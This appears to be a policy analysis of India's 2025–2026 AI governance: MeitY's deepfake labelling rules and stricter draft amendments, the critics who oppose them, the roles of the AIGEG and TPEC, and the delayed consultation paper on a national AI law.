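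Labels mainly work on people willing to follow the rules. An advertising agency has a reputation to protect, so it will probably label an AI-generated actor. A fraudster will use software that adds no label, or crop the label out, and the platform then has to recognise the fake without it.

By late April, MeitY had proposed stricter rules. According to IAPP, the draft would require labels on AI-generated video to stay clearly visible throughout, and audio to start with a disclosure. Platforms would also have to embed permanent data that allowed others to trace the content to the system that produced it.

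The Editors Guild of India and the DIGIPUB News India Foundation demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments, which they saw as a threat to press freedom. The Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". Critics might worry about the tracing requirement because it could help the police identify people who use AI systems. Data that identifies a system does not by itself identify its user, but if the company behind the system keeps user accounts, the police could ask it who made a video mocking a politician. The same information could help them find someone who made sexual deepfakes of a classmate.

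A good review would decide how to allow the second use without encouraging the first. The AIGEG and the TPEC existed by then and could have done this review, but it is not publicly known whether MeitY asked them to. Neither body has a member from the press or a civil liberties group, so they would have needed to consult widely.

The new bodies cannot be blamed for playing no part in the February rules. MeitY also had good reason to act early, since its draft was already out and the committee itself wanted urgent action. Still, the episode shows that MeitY can regulate without a coordinating group when it already has the legal power, as it did here under the Information Technology Act.

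Deepfakes are also unusually easy for one minister to handle, since Vaishnaw heads both the IT and broadcasting ministries. The AIGEG would be more useful against voice-cloning fraud. If a criminal imitated a woman's son on the phone and persuaded her to transfer money, the police, her bank and her phone company would all have to act quickly to stop him, and no single ministry controls all three.

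Vaishnaw does not think the February rules solved the problem. On 8 October he said that deepfakes were improving so quickly that people found it increasingly hard to tell them from genuine content. A late review could still help, and would have an advantage over one in 2025 because platforms should now have several months of data on how often they miss unlabelled fakes and how long removal takes.

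### The planned AI law

In December 2025, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage, EconoTimes noted. The government's position had begun to change by the end of April.

That month, Aryan reported that the unified legal framework officials expected the AIGEG to promote would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of small language models. One official argued that AI posed challenges that the existing rules for internet companies did not cover.

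The officials seem to have used "regulatory sandboxes" in an unusual sense. In the Guidelines, sandboxes give companies some legal immunity during tests, but in the April account they were limits that AI products "must not overstep". That sounds more like ordinary regulation, and it would add to a start-up's obligations rather than relax them.

Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper on 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. He wanted it to cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and retraining, among other subjects. He also said industry had to take "primary responsibility" for the risks.

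He also repeated the government's view that law alone cannot control AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology itself. For example, an image generator might label every picture it makes. The approach suits requirements that software can check. A program can confirm that a picture has a label, but it would struggle to decide whether months of conversation with a chatbot had made a teenager's depression worse. For harms of that kind, the government would still need investigators and a law that gave them access to the company's records.

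On 8 October Vaishnaw spoke mostly of regulations, some of which MeitY can issue itself as rules under the Information Technology Act, as it did for labelling. On 23 October he went further and said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). A new law would take longer because Parliament has to pass it, but it could create powers that no existing Act contains.

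His speech left most of the paper's content open. EconoTimes reported that he named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as fields adopting AI quickly, but proposed no obligations for them. He wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He did not explain why the government had changed its mind. He no longer gave a deadline, promising the paper only "in the coming weeks".

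The original deadline passed around 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported MeitY's explanation for the delay and also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That announcement is unlikely to fully explain the delay, since the paper was already four weeks late by then.

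MeitY has a reasonable argument for waiting. If it based a consultation paper on the abilities of last spring's models, it might ask the public the wrong questions, especially about cybersecurity. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a ministry that waits for the technology to stop changing may never publish anything. A consultation paper is also easy to correct. MeitY could release the sections on deepfakes, liability and retraining now and add one on the most advanced models later.

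The move towards a law has also come before some of the preparatory work was finished. If Parliament wants stricter duties for high-risk AI, it has to define "high-risk", which was one purpose of the risk framework. To divide liability between developers and the companies that use their models, it needs the principles that the committee asked for in the short term. MeitY could still include drafts of the framework and the principles in the consultation paper and collect comments on everything at once. That would be quicker than finishing the action list first, but companies and the public would have more to absorb in a single consultation.

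It is unclear what part the AIGEG and the TPEC played. The April account describes only what officials expected the group to do. According to IANS, Vaishnaw said when he announced the paper in October that he would ask "the department" to produce it, which suggests that MeitY's own staff were responsible for writing it. EconoTimes did not mention either body in its report on his later speech.

The bodies may still have influenced the plan. Vaishnaw chairs the AIGEG, so he could have heard the case for a law there and announced it as minister. Retraining is one of the group's tasks and is on his list of subjects for the paper. But MeitY already paid for AI training before the group existed, so it did not need the AIGEG to suggest the subject. The paper may provide better evidence of the bodies' influence, particularly if it includes work by the Chief Economic Adviser or another member from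 outside MeitY.
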